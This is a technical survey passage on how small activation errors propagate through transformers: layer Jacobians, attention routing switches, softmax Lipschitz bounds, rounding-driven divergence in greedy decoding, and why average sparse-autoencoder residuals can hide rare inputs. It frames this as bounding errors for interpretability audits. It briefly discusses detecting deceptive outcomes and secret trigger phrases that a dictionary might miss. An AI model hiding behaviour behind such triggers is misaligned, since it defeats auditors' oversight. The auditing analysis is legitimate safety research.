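*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* computed exact Jacobians for every layer of three full-sized language models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia excerpts. Each layer's Jacobian includes the addition step. The paper passed each token through the layer alone, with no other tokens to attend to, so the results leave out errors that work by redirecting attention.

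Some of the figures describe Jacobians for individual inputs and others describe the average of all 1,000. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose layers the paper numbers from 0 to 31, they are:

| Quantity | Value | Kind of Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| Condition number, layers 0–4 | about 1,000,000 | individual (median) |
| Condition number, layers 5–19 | about 100 to 1,000 | individual (median) |
| Condition number, layers 20–31 | about 100,000 to 1,000,000 | individual (median) |
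| Eigenvalues larger than 1 in size, layers 5–19 | 17 to 30% | average |
| Effective rank, all layers combined | 6.7 | not stated, probably average |
| The same, with the non-normal part removed | 45.4 | average |

The condition number is a layer's largest gain divided by its smallest. In the late layers, a value of a million mostly reflects directions that a layer wipes out almost completely, rather than large growth. The largest gain stays fairly steady from the middle of the model onward, while the smallest collapses near the end. This fits the responses near −1 that Patrawala and colleagues found.

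The layers are also strongly non-normal, especially the early ones. The paper measures non-normality, on a scale from 0 to 1, as how much of a matrix's Frobenius norm (its total size) the eigenvalues don't account for. The score for the average Jacobians falls from 0.91 in the early layers to 0.47 in the late ones. The two-by-two matrix above would score 0.97. So the modest share of large eigenvalues in the middle layers is only weak evidence that those layers shrink errors.

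To extend the analysis from single layers to the whole model, the paper multiplied the layers' Jacobians together and computed the effective rank of the product, which measures how evenly the squared gains are spread over directions. If seven directions had equal gains and all others had none, the effective rank would be 7. In Llama, it was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together, out of 4,096 directions. In Gemma, it was 5.9 for all layers together.

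An effective rank of 6.7 shows that the gain is very concentrated, but it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that only about seven directions survive the later layers. One direction with a gain of 140 and 4,095 directions with a gain of exactly 1 would have the same effective rank, and every direction would survive. How often layers oppose the errors they receive is better evidence of whether the remaining directions shrink in absolute terms.

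Training creates this concentration. OLMo's developers released checkpoints from before and during training, so the computation could be repeated on a model with the same architecture and random weights. The effective rank of the full product was about 326 in that model. After training, it was 42 according to the paper's text and 55.5 according to one of its tables, which is six to eight times lower. The true fall is probably larger, because the computation kept only the 512 strongest directions, which capped the effective rank at 512. Llama's starting figure of 436 appears to be subject to the same cap.

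Non-normality causes much of the concentration. The paper split each average Jacobian into a part that holds the eigenvalues and a remainder that makes the matrix non-normal. In the two-by-two example, the remainder is the entry 5. Removing the remainder from every layer of Llama raised the effective rank of the product from 7.1 to 45.4, and doubling it lowered the rank to 2.5. The rank changed in the same way in OLMo and Gemma but hardly changed in the untrained OLMo. When the paper replaced Llama's remainder with random numbers of the same total size, the effective rank rose to 216, so the effect depends on the remainder's trained pattern as well as its size.

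However, the directions in which a layer's output is strongest rarely match those to which the next layer is most sensitive. The paper compared the top 64 of each. Their overlap was about chance level in Llama and Gemma, and twice that in trained OLMo, but still only 3%. An error that gets the largest possible gain at one layer will therefore usually not get it again at the next, much as in the two-by-two example.

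### Averages and individual inputs

The figure of 7.1 comes from multiplying average Jacobians, and its closeness to the headline figure of 6.7 suggests that the headline figure used averages too. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* proves that an average can misrepresent every matrix that went into it, using two constructions whose averages err in opposite directions.

In one example, every input's Jacobian has the same steeply falling list of gains, but each input assigns those gains to the same set of directions in a different random order. Each Jacobian therefore has a few high-leverage directions, but they don't show up in the average over many inputs, where all directions have equal gain.

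In a simple example, each input's Jacobian has the same gain s along two directions. The response along the first direction always has the same sign, while the response along the second is positive for half the inputs and negative for the rest. The average Jacobian therefore has gain s along the first direction and zero along the second, even though an error along the second changes the output on every input as much as an equal-sized error along the first.

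The paper also compares its per-token Jacobians, 768 for each language model, with their mean. Plots of their gains and strongest directions illustrate that the mean can differ greatly from the individual Jacobians. An effective rank of seven for the mean therefore doesn't imply that each input has about seven high-leverage directions, or that all inputs share the same seven.

### A small perturbation followed through the layers

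Jaca and colleagues moved a token's embedding by a tiny amount in various directions, ran the whole model, and recorded how far the perturbed activations were from the originals after each layer. This more direct method measures the combined effect of attention, normalization and every other component, and it doesn't require averaging matrices.

The perturbation grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network, and shrank in the last layers. Jaca and colleagues interpret the plateau as the stage where the model mixes information from the context, and the shrinking as the model narrowing its prediction to a next token. They found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters.

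Because the measured gain varies by layer, how much an SAE residual grows or shrinks depends on where the SAE sits. A residual introduced in the first layers goes through both the early growth and the late contraction, while one introduced in the middle of the model goes through only the contraction. The SAE's position alone doesn't determine the effect on the logits, because the final normalization depends on the length of the activation when it gets there.

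In the plateau, the size of the perturbation was almost exactly proportional to its initial size. The fitted exponent was 0.993 ± 0.007, where 1 would be perfect proportionality. This is encouraging for finding a bound, because the first-order rule assumes such proportionality. At the smallest sizes, rounding errors obscured the pattern.

This result is reassuring only for very small errors, however. The perturbations in the main experiments had lengths around 0.0004, while an SAE's residual is often a substantial fraction of the activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that KL divergence rises sharply beyond a certain length, so proportionality can fail for errors of realistic size.

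### What concentrated gains do to a bound

Suppose a 4,096-dimensional model had equal gain in seven directions and zero gain in all others. The typical gain of a random error would then be about 4% of the largest, and the error's effect would nearly always be at most a modest multiple of its length.

Real residuals aren't random, but they don't seem close to the worst case. In GPT-2 small, their gain was at most about twice that of random errors, whereas an error entirely within the seven directions would have 24 times the gain of a random one.

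A bound based only on the error's length must still allow for that factor of 24. As training concentrates the gain, the average error has a smaller effect relative to the worst one, so the average becomes a poorer guide to what the bound must cover.

If the same seven directions had all the gain on every input, an auditor could measure only the component of e along those directions and get a far tighter bound than one based on the full length of e. Karvonen's success with a rank-2 correction suggests that a few shared directions do account for much of the damage on ordinary inputs. But the high-gain directions may be different on the rare input that worries an auditor, and in the second construction above, no amount of averaging would find them.

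## How a small error can redirect attention

An attention head copies mostly from the tokens with the highest scores, so an error that reorders the scores can replace one token's content with another's. Derivatives at the real activation may not reveal this, because the head's response can be almost flat there and very steep a short distance away.

### From scores to copied content

Take one head at one position. Let x be the activation there after normalization, and let x₁, …, xₙ be the normalized activations at all positions up to and including that one. The head multiplies x by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies each xⱼ by two other matrices to get a key and a value, vⱼ. The score of token j is the dot product of the query and its key, divided by a constant. With the query matrix, the key matrix and the constant combined into a single query-key matrix M, the score is

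sⱼ = xᵀ M xⱼ.

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

o = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ.

An error e that turns x into x − e changes each score by −eᵀMxⱼ. As with logits, only the gaps between scores matter. The gap between tokens 1 and 2 changes by

−eᵀ M (x₁ − x₂),

which is at most the length of e times the length of M(x₁ − x₂). Call this second length the effective length of the key difference. An error eⱼ at an earlier position changes that token's key, and so its score, by −xᵀMeⱼ. The replacement test usually alters both positions at once, which adds a further term, eᵀMeⱼ.

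Writing a prime for every quantity after the error, the change in the head's output splits exactly into two sums:

o′ − o = Σ aⱼ(vⱼ′ − vⱼ) + Σ (aⱼ′ − aⱼ)vⱼ′.

The mixing term on the left is the old mixture of changed content, and the routing term on the right comes from the change in the mixture. Jaca and colleagues derive the same split for very small errors.

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the mixing term is an average of the changes in the values and can't be longer than the largest change. The size of the error doesn't limit the routing term in this way. If a share m of the weight moves from token 1 to token 2, the routing term equals m(v₂′ − v₁′), so its length depends on how much the two tokens' contents differ. A small error that moves all the weight from token 1 to token 2 replaces the first token's content with the second's. The routing term can never be longer than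 the largest distance between two values, so a complete swap is the worst that routing can do.

### The softmax Jacobian

For very small changes in the scores, the Jacobian of the softmax gives the changes in the weights:

J = diag(a) − aaᵀ,

where diag(a) is the matrix with the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Raising one score by a small amount δ raises that token's weight by aⱼ(1 − aⱼ)δ and lowers every other weight aₖ by aⱼaₖδ.

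Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* that for two tokens with weights 1 − ε and ε, the largest gain of J is 2ε(1 − ε). This is 1/2 when the tokens have equal weight and approaches zero as one token's weight approaches 1. Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that 1/2 is the smallest upper bound that holds for any number of tokens. Many earlier analyses had assumed a bound of 1.

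In trained models, the ratio of the change in attention weights to the change in attention scores can come very close to 1/2. Nair slightly perturbed the scores that two language models computed on 100 prompts from a test of physical common sense. The largest ratio was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B. These are maxima over a great many attention distributions, so they don't describe a typical one. A ratio this high requires some token to have about half the attention weight.

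Since the limit is below 1, softmax by itself never enlarges an error. An error can grow only in the multiplications before softmax, by the query-key matrix and the other activations, or in the multiplication by the values after it.

Attention is saturated when nearly all the weight lies on one token. Every entry of J then contains a factor close to zero, so J is close to zero, and so is the routing term for very small errors. Yudin and colleagues conclude that sufficiently concentrated attention has a stabilizing effect. This is correct when the error is small enough for J to approximate its effect, but a residual may be larger.

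### A flat derivative and a sudden switch

Suppose an attention head has two tokens to attend to, and the first leads by a score gap of 5. The first token's weight is then 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.993. The query has an error of length 0.2, and the key difference has an effective length of 50, so the error can change the gap by up to 0.2 × 50 = 10. The derivative of the weight with respect to the gap is 0.993 × 0.00669, or about 0.0066.

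| Reduction in the gap | Weight predicted by the derivative | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.987 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 0.973 | 0.881 |
| 5 | 0.960 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 0.947 | 0.119 |
| 10 | 0.927 | 0.007 |

For the full reduction of 10, a linear estimate from the derivative has the first token losing about 0.07 of the attention weight. It actually loses 0.99, so the head copies almost entirely from the other token. A near-zero gradient therefore doesn't guarantee that errors of realistic size will have little effect on a head.

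Yet the wide gap does protect the head against smaller errors. Reducing the gap by 1 lowers the leading token's weight by only 0.011. To lower that weight to 0.5, the error has to close the whole gap, which takes a length of at least 5/50 = 0.1. So an auditor who wants to rule out a switch should compare the score gap with the largest change the error could make to it, rather than rely on the slope at the starting point.

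The example also depends on the error's direction, because an error this small can reverse the choice only if it lies mostly along M(x₁ − x₂). In the model that Jaca and colleagues studied, activations have 1,536 entries, and RMS normalization gives them a length of about 39 before any learned rescaling. An error of length 0.2 is about half a percent of that. In a random direction, it would typically change the gap by only about 0.26 and leave the first token with a weight of 0.991.

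Formal bounds have the same problem. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) gives a local bound on attention's gain that depends on the attention weights at the starting activation x. For errors of finite size, Emadi replaces the weight-dependent factor with its maximum, because the weights along the path from x to x̂ aren't known in advance. A bound that holds over a whole region is therefore no tighter when attention is saturated at x.

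In the fully saturated limit, each token attends to just one token. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) analyzes this limit for a single attention layer with an unstructured query-key matrix and very many dimensions, where the attended token is chosen at random. When noise is added to the input, the output stays correlated with the original only if the same token is still selected. The layer's stability equals the stability of the copied content multiplied by the probability that the selection doesn't change.

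### Many tokens at once

With n tokens and one of them ahead of all the others by the same gap, the leading token's weight is

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−gap)).

If the leading token's attention score is 5 higher than each other token's, it gets 99.3% of the weight against one competitor but only about 13% in a text of 1,000 tokens. To reach 99.3% there, it needs a gap of about 11.9. The larger gap makes attention much more robust to an error that raises a single competitor's score, but an error that lowers the leading token's score by 5 relative to all the others still halves its weight.

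Attention can also respond strongly when no token has much weight. Measured by Euclidean length, the softmax is very insensitive in this case, since the largest gain of J is 1/n when n tokens have equal weight. Yudin and colleagues note that the gain is small for both uniform and saturated attention. However, an error in the query changes all the scores together. Suppose 1,000 tokens have equal weights, and an error raises half of the scores by 1 and lowers the other half by 1. The favored half then goes from 50% of the weight to 88%. Each weight changes by less than 0.001, but 38% of the head's attention has moved. If the two halves contain systematically different information, the output can change a lot.

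Emadi uses a measure that captures this. It limits the largest change in any single score and adds up the absolute changes in all the weights. The largest gain is then

θ = 4 p(S)(1 − p(S)),

where S is the set of tokens whose total weight p(S) is closest to one half. What matters is how evenly the attention can divide into two groups. With 1,000 equal weights, θ has its maximum value of 1. If one token has weight 1 − κ, and κ is at most one half, θ is 4κ(1 − κ), or about 0.027 in the two-token example. By either measure, saturated attention is locally flat. They disagree about attention spread over many tokens, and for an error in the query Emadi's is the more relevant one.

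It also shows why attention can become more focused without becoming less sensitive. Emadi trained three GPT-2-type models with 774 million parameters each and tracked their attention through early training. The average largest attention weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174. Computing θ exactly is hard for long texts, so Emadi used a lower bound. The median of that bound stayed near 1 in every sampled layer at every checkpoint, so at least half of the sampled attention distributions in each layer kept nearly the maximum sensitivity. In a minority, one token came to dominate and θ fell. Fully trained models may have more saturated heads.

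### Attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that no single constant limits the gain of standard attention over all possible inputs. A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose a head attends to two tokens at R and −R, which serve as both keys and values, and the query is a number q. With M equal to 1, the scores are qR and −qR, and the head outputs

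R tanh(qR).

At q = 0 the two tokens share the weight equally and the output is 0. The slope there is R², which is 100 when R is 10 and 10,000 when R is 100. R is squared because moving the tokens further apart both makes the switch between them quicker and makes their contents more different.

Kim and colleagues' proof follows the same logic. They place one token at zero, which makes its attention uniform, and show that its sensitivity then grows with the variance of the tokens it attends to. That variance has no upper limit. Sensitivity remains unbounded even with bias terms in the queries and keys. They also propose a form of attention that scores tokens by the distance between query and key, which has a global constant if the query and key matrices are the same. Because this is a different architecture, its guarantee doesn't apply to models that use dot products.

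A constant does exist if no input activation is longer than some R. For attention in which each token sees only itself and earlier tokens, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that the Lipschitz constant of one head is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖M‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n),

where V is the value matrix, ‖V‖ and ‖M‖ are the largest gains of the two matrices, and n is the number of tokens. For long texts, this grows in proportion to the square root of n. When ‖M‖R² is large, it also grows roughly with R², as in the one-dimensional example.

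The mixing term alone can produce the factor of √n. If every position attends to the same token, an error of length 1 in that token's value appears in all n outputs, and the concatenated errors have length √n. This matters for the replacement test because it also concatenates the residuals of all positions. Saturation is also less protective than J suggests, because when many positions attend to one token, their routing term is almost zero but they all copy any error in that token.

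### Growth on real text

Castin and colleagues constructed artificial inputs that reach the square-root rate, but they found slower growth on real text. They measured the largest gain of individual attention layers on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a set of news articles. In pretrained BERT, an older Google language model, the gain grew roughly with the fourth root of the length. At that rate, making a text 16 times as long doubles the gain, whereas the square-root rate would quadruple it.

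GPT-2 also showed growth near the fourth root, but only with random weights. In the trained GPT-2, the gain could grow faster than the square root. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed R, because GPT-2's learned position encodings make the typical length of the normalized activations depend on the length of the text. But the slower growth in BERT is weak evidence about trained language models in general.

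Jaca and colleagues found growth close to the square root in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a much newer model than BERT or GPT-2. They suggest this rate is to be expected if the activations in a long text point in many different directions. So the rate seems to depend on the model, and the fourth root may be too optimistic for current models.

All these measurements are local. They give the largest gain for a vanishingly small error at each tested input, so they would miss a switch like the one in the two-token example.

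### What normalization changes

Kim and colleagues' proof needs tokens that are arbitrarily far apart, which normalization prevents inside a standard language model. Castin and colleagues explain that normalization puts every activation on an ellipsoid whose size depends only on learned parameters, so R is fixed and a Lipschitz constant exists. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, also don't consider the need for bounded inputs a significant limitation, since a model has only finitely many possible inputs.

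That settles whether a constant exists, but the constant may still be too large to be useful. In Castin and colleagues' two BERT settings, the typical lengths were about 15.5 and 21.5, so R² is already about 240 and 460. They also estimated the largest score that two activations of realistic length can produce when they point along a direction to which a head responds strongly. In trained BERT and GPT-2, this score was on the order of 100 to 1,000. With R around 20, key differences can then have effective lengths of roughly 10 to 100. The 50 in the two-token example is therefore possible for activations that point in unfavorable directions, though it needn't be typical.

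Some steep regions also remain after normalization. Normalization fixes the length of x, but the query matrix can still map x to a very short query. All the scores are then close together, and a small error can determine which token scores highest.

Normalization itself amplifies a small error most when the activation is short. For LayerNorm, a common form of normalization, Emadi bounds this amplification by the largest learned scale factor divided by √ε, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.00001, a common choice, the bound is about 316 times that scale factor. Any bound on the whole step from the residual stream to the attention output has to include this amplification, even though few activations are short enough to come near the maximum.

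### Saturation and gain in a trained model

How much saturation matters depends on how common it is. Jaca and colleagues measured the entropy of attention in every head and layer of their model and divided it by the highest value possible for the number of visible tokens. This ratio is 0 if all the weight lies on one token and 1 if all tokens have equal weight. The ratio fluctuated between 0.4 and 0.8. With 1,000 visible tokens, 0.4 corresponds to attention spread evenly over about 16 tokens, and 0.8 to about 250.

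Full saturation was thus not typical in this model, and the routing term remained active. Derivatives are less misleading when attention isn't saturated, but the score gap is also smaller, so a smaller error can redirect attention. The range doesn't rule out saturation at particular positions, where attention could still switch suddenly. Entropy also isn't a direct measure of sensitivity. If two of 1,000 tokens split all the weight equally, the entropy ratio is only 0.1, even though the softmax has its largest gain at a two-way tie.

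Attention's largest gain, which includes an error's effects on later positions, exceeded 1 in every layer of this model. The largest gains of the combined query and key matrices and of the combined value and output matrices were also above 1. These gains do not establish that attention enlarges a dictionary's residual. None of these studies measured how far SAE residuals move attention scores compared with the gaps between those scores, so they do not establish how often the residuals redirect attention.

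Another experiment by Jaca and colleagues confirms that attention carries errors from one position to another. They slightly altered the embeddings of a prompt, limited how far back each token could attend, and checked when the generated text first differed from the original run. When each token could attend only to itself, the text never changed. With very small windows, it changed almost immediately. With medium windows, it never changed, because the model first generated enough tokens identical to the original run's to push the altered prompt out of the window. With large windows, the prompt stayed in the window and the text changed after a delay.

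## How a small change in logits becomes different text

A standard transformer's logits are a continuous function of its activations. Making an activation error small enough therefore makes the change in the logits arbitrarily small, even where attention shifts sharply. Choosing a token is discontinuous, so a small change in the logits can lead to a different token. The model then computes later tokens from the changed text, however small the original error was.

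### A step at the tie

Greedy decoding, the simplest way to generate text, outputs the token with the highest logit at every position. Suppose "yes" has the highest logit and leads "no" by 0.001. An error that narrows this lead by 0.0009 doesn't change the output, but one that narrows it by 0.0011 changes the output to "no". If a different token counts as a change of 1, the second error has a gain of about 900 from logits to choice. With a lead of 0.000001, an error just large enough to change the token has a gain of about a million. Leads can be arbitrarily small, so no finite constant bounds the gain for every input, and a guarantee about the chosen token has to include a condition on the size of the lead.

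Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. With two tokens and a logit gap of Δ, the leading token has probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T)),

where T, the temperature, sets how evenly the model spreads its choices. The curve is steepest at the tie, where its slope is 1/(4T). At T = 1, changing the gap by 0.002 therefore moves the probability by at most 0.0005. At T = 0.01, the same change can move it by almost 0.05, and as T approaches zero the curve turns into the step of greedy decoding.

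A small shift in the probabilities can still change a single draw. Programs typically pick a token by comparing a random number between 0 and 1 with the probabilities. If two runs use the same random number, they pick different tokens only when it falls between the old probability and the new one. For a shift of 0.0005, the chance of this is at most 1 in 2,000. A small error therefore rarely changes the sampled token, but when it does, the new token is not necessarily similar to the old one.

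### Rounding errors as a natural experiment

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order when it handles more prompts at once. The same model can then compute slightly different logits for the same prompt, which gives researchers naturally occurring small errors to study.

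*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such case. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The gap between the two logits had changed by about 0.125, which was enough for greedy decoding to choose "have" instead of "know".

Such reversals are rare per token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) ran the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. In FP16, a 16-bit number format, the top token changed in 62 of 32,640 predictions, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 1,405 predictions where the two highest logits were within 0.05 of each other. In a similar test with 32-bit numbers, no top token changed.

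The size of the error inside the network may be a poor guide to which choices it reverses. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared FP16 with BF16, a coarser 16-bit format. For TinyLlama-1.1B, the errors in the layers before the output were about the same size whether or not the two texts diverged. But the median margin was about 0.00001 at the first token that differed, compared with 5.9 at matched positions in texts that stayed the same.

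Rare reversals still add up over a text. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a fine-tuned version of their model answer 256 grade-school math problems in BF16, batching changed the top token at about 0.65% of positions but changed the text of 53.8% of answers. This is what independent reversals would produce, since an average answer had 119 tokens and

1 − (1 − 0.0065)¹¹⁹ ≈ 0.54.

Training the model to widen its margins reduced the share of answers with different text to 38.1%, but also lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Reversals became less frequent, but they still happened at margins of up to 0.625, compared with 0.5 without this training, so the margin needed to rule one out did not shrink.

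### After the first different token

Each generated token becomes input for the next prediction. If two runs choose the same token, they feed the same embedding back into the model, and the error remains only in the activations stored from earlier positions. If they choose different tokens, the new inputs differ by the distance between those tokens' embeddings. Later activations then change as much as they would after any other token substitution, however small the original error was.

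Jaca and colleagues observed both stages in their greedy runs with slightly altered prompts. At first, the altered and original runs produced the same tokens, and the distance between their activations sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, the distance jumped, and the texts quickly diverged. About 90% of the pairs followed this pattern. Smooth exponential growth fitted the jumps poorly, so they used the number of tokens before the first difference as their main measure of sensitivity.

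The text results come from a single small model. The alterations were about as small as the rounding floor that Jaca and colleagues measured, so rounding may have contributed to some of the divergence. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the source of the error, and Du and colleagues also saw texts diverge when they changed only the number format. In most of their models, the median position of the first different token was between 34 and 50, and some texts agreed for more than 200 tokens before diverging.

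The usual replacement test leaves out this feedback because both runs receive the same fixed text, however much their predictions differ. A low KL divergence on that text doesn't show what the model would have written after first choosing a different token.

### Rounding artifacts and real sensitivity

Some of the most extreme sensitivity figures describe a computer's arithmetic more than the function the network is meant to compute. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) moved input embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B in steps close to or below the spacing between neighboring numbers that the computer can store. After each step, they divided the change in the final activation by the length of the step. The median ratio was zero, while the mean ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million.

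Most steps disappeared in rounding. A few pushed some number across a rounding boundary, and later layers enlarged the resulting error. The ratios were huge because the steps were tiny, but the jumps were small in absolute terms. Islam and colleagues report a maximum drift in the final activation of between about 0.0001 and 0.015 over a whole series of steps.

A small jump in the logits can change which token wins when the top two are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues constructed an input for which the two highest logits were almost equal, then tested a grid of points within 0.00000001 of it along each axis. About 16% of neighboring pairs of grid points had different winning tokens, and the points where each token won formed hundreds of disconnected patches. With exact arithmetic, the network would be almost linear over such a small region, so a nearly straight line would normally separate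 the points where one token wins from those where the other does.

Two further results point to rounding as the cause of the erratic pattern:

- The smallest change to the input that altered the final activation had a similar length along all 4,096 directions tested, although their gains ranged from 615 to almost zero.
- A single measurement with a tiny step gave a gain above 900 along the most sensitive direction. Averaging up to 100 slightly perturbed runs brought it to about 600, close to the true value of 615.

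Higher precision moved the erratic behavior to smaller perturbations without eliminating it.

A bound can treat rounding separately. If rounding moves the computed logits by at most r from their exact values, then replacing x with x̂ changes the computed logits by at most

C‖e‖ + 2r,

where C applies to the exact function. A dictionary's residual is far longer than the steps that produced the million-fold ratios, so those ratios are no reason to expect a similar gain for e. At a perturbation length of 0.1, Islam and colleagues found that directions with larger Jacobian gains again produced larger changes. Better arithmetic can shrink r, but it can't remove the ties, since the exact function also has inputs at which two logits are equal.

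### Different words and the same answer

Different text often leads to the same result. Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solve programming problems in the two 16-bit formats. The model wrote identical text for only 26.2% of the problems, but running the code gave the same outcome for 97.6%. The model solved about half of the problems, so the outcomes don't agree just because it failed nearly all of them.

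Similar average scores can also hide changes on individual problems. On 100 grade-school math problems, the same model scored 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16, but 19 problems changed between right and wrong. Nine were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which scored 66% with its normal prompt format, only 2% of the problems changed this way.

Yuan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition math under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. With greedy decoding in BF16, the model's text differed in at least one combination for more than 90% of the problems in one set, while the standard deviation of accuracy was about 1 percentage point. On a harder set of only 30 problems, the standard deviation was about 9 points, or nearly three problems. When they sampled 64 answers per problem in BF16 and averaged the results, the standard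 deviation across six combinations was below 0.4 points. Averaging many samples estimates the probability of a correct answer, which seems to have changed much less than the individual greedy answers did.

Feedback can enlarge rounding differences even without a discrete choice of token at each step. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) studied loops in which the model's next input is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. When Jones changed the rounding by changing only how the computer grouped requests into batches, the most probable tokens came to differ in 173 of 192 loops that were already chaotic, but in only 7 of 192 that had settled into repeating text. These loops also differ from ordinary generation in using a fixed prompt with a one-token window.

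In a related procedure with a growing context, Jones asked two Qwen2.5 models to solve 96 two-digit additions:

| Model and temperature | Correct answers when run alone | Answers changed by batching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, T = 1 | 23 of 96 | 56% |
| 7 billion parameters, T ≈ 1.6 | not given | 55% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, T ≈ 2.5 | 90 of 96 | none |
| 7 billion parameters, T ≈ 2.5 | 96 of 96 | none |

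In 24 of the 53 changes for the larger model, one of the two runs gave no number. Much of the instability therefore appeared where the procedure was already working badly. With ordinary greedy reasoning, the larger model correctly answered 89% of a set of grade-school math problems, and batching changed 2.3% of its answers.

Batching changed 10% to 29% of answers from three reasoning models, depending on the model and method. Nearly all of these changes occurred on problems where a run reached its token limit. When both runs finished within their limits, only 3 of 957 answers changed. With a longer limit, batching still changed 8.6% of one model's answers under continuous feedback and 17.2% under ordinary sampling.

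These results are a reason not to treat every change in wording as a change in conduct. But they mostly concern tasks where many different texts can reach the same checkable result. Whether a model admits a mistake may depend on one early word, and texts that differ in that word have no correct final number to converge on.

Actions add another source of feedback, because an agent's next input depends on what its last command did. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems. Runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to use different strategies. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where ten runs of one agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems. The agents' environments and the software that ran the models may both have contributed to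 this spread, so it can't be attributed to rounding alone.

### Which behavior a bound should name

A bound proportional to the length of e can hold for logits and, at a fixed temperature above zero, for next-token probabilities. Guaranteeing the same greedy token also requires the top logit to lead the next one by a large enough margin. Guaranteeing the same greedy text requires such a margin at every position, because one changed token can change everything after it. Identical text would guarantee the same answer, but the programming results show that this requirement may be much stricter than an auditor needs.

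With sampling, a bound on probabilities can extend to answers and actions. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Suppose replacing x with x̂ changes every next-token distribution by at most δ in this measure, whatever text came before. Then the probability of any outcome that depends on n generated tokens changes by at most

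nδ.

The two texts don't have to match. The outcome can be a wrong answer, a deceptive statement or a command to delete a file, provided the environment responds identically to the same commands in both runs.

Under this formula, keeping the change below one percentage point over 1,000 tokens requires a δ below 0.00001, even after texts that nobody has tested. An auditor concerned about deception would therefore have to specify the deceptive outcome, the temperature and the maximum length of the text.

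## What a single figure for residual size hides

A bound multiplies C by the length of the residual, but papers nearly always report that length as an average over ordinary text. The average can be low even if the residual is very long on a rare input. Even on a single input, a short residual can be the sum of long parts that cancel. An unidentified feature may also lie in the reconstruction, where it adds nothing to the residual.

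### Averages and rare inputs

Suppose a dictionary lacks a feature that fires on one token in a million and, when it fires, is as large as a typical activation. The omission causes an error as large as the activation itself on that token, but averaged over all tokens it adds only about one millionth to the unexplained share of the variance. If the dictionary's other errors leave 20% of the variance unexplained, the omission raises that to 20.0001%.

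The average size of a residual limits how often large residuals can occur. By Markov's inequality, if a quantity is never negative and has average m, it reaches t or more in at most m/t of cases. Let r be the squared length of the residual at one token, divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. The average of r is the fraction of variance the dictionary leaves unexplained. If that is 0.2, at most 20% of tokens can have a residual at least as long as the typical distance from the mean (r = 1), and at most 0.2% can have one at least ten times as long (r = 100). To lower the first limit from 20% to one in a million, the dictionary would have to explain 99.9999% of the variance.

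The average alone can't give a stricter limit, because the residual could be zero on 80% of tokens and at full length on the other 20%. The inequality also applies only to the kind of text used to compute the average. If someone can choose the input, as with a secret trigger phrase, it doesn't matter how rare that input is on the web.

The sample may not contain the rare input. If occurrences are independent, a feature that occurs on one in a million tokens has a 12% chance of never appearing in a sample of about 2.1 million tokens, the size McDougall and colleagues used. The effect of removing a residual can also be much larger at some tokens than at others, as Gurnee's single-token results showed.

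Training a dictionary on squared error only weakly favors learning rare features. Learning a feature that fires with frequency p and strength s lowers the average squared error by at most about ps². A feature that fires on one token in a million therefore lowers the error no more than one that fires on one token in a thousand at 3% of the first feature's strength. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features fired much more often than others, three SAE designs recovered 7 to 9% of the features and the best design recovered 43%, mainly the most active ones. The artificial features were independent of one another, which real features often aren't.

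The average can also hide poor reconstruction of most tokens when a few have unusually long activations. Suppose 1% of activations have length 1,000 and the dictionary reconstructs them perfectly, while the other 99% have length 10 and residuals of length 6. The dictionary misses 36% of the squared length on 99% of tokens, but the overall unexplained share is only about 0.4%, because the long activations account for about 99% of the total squared length.

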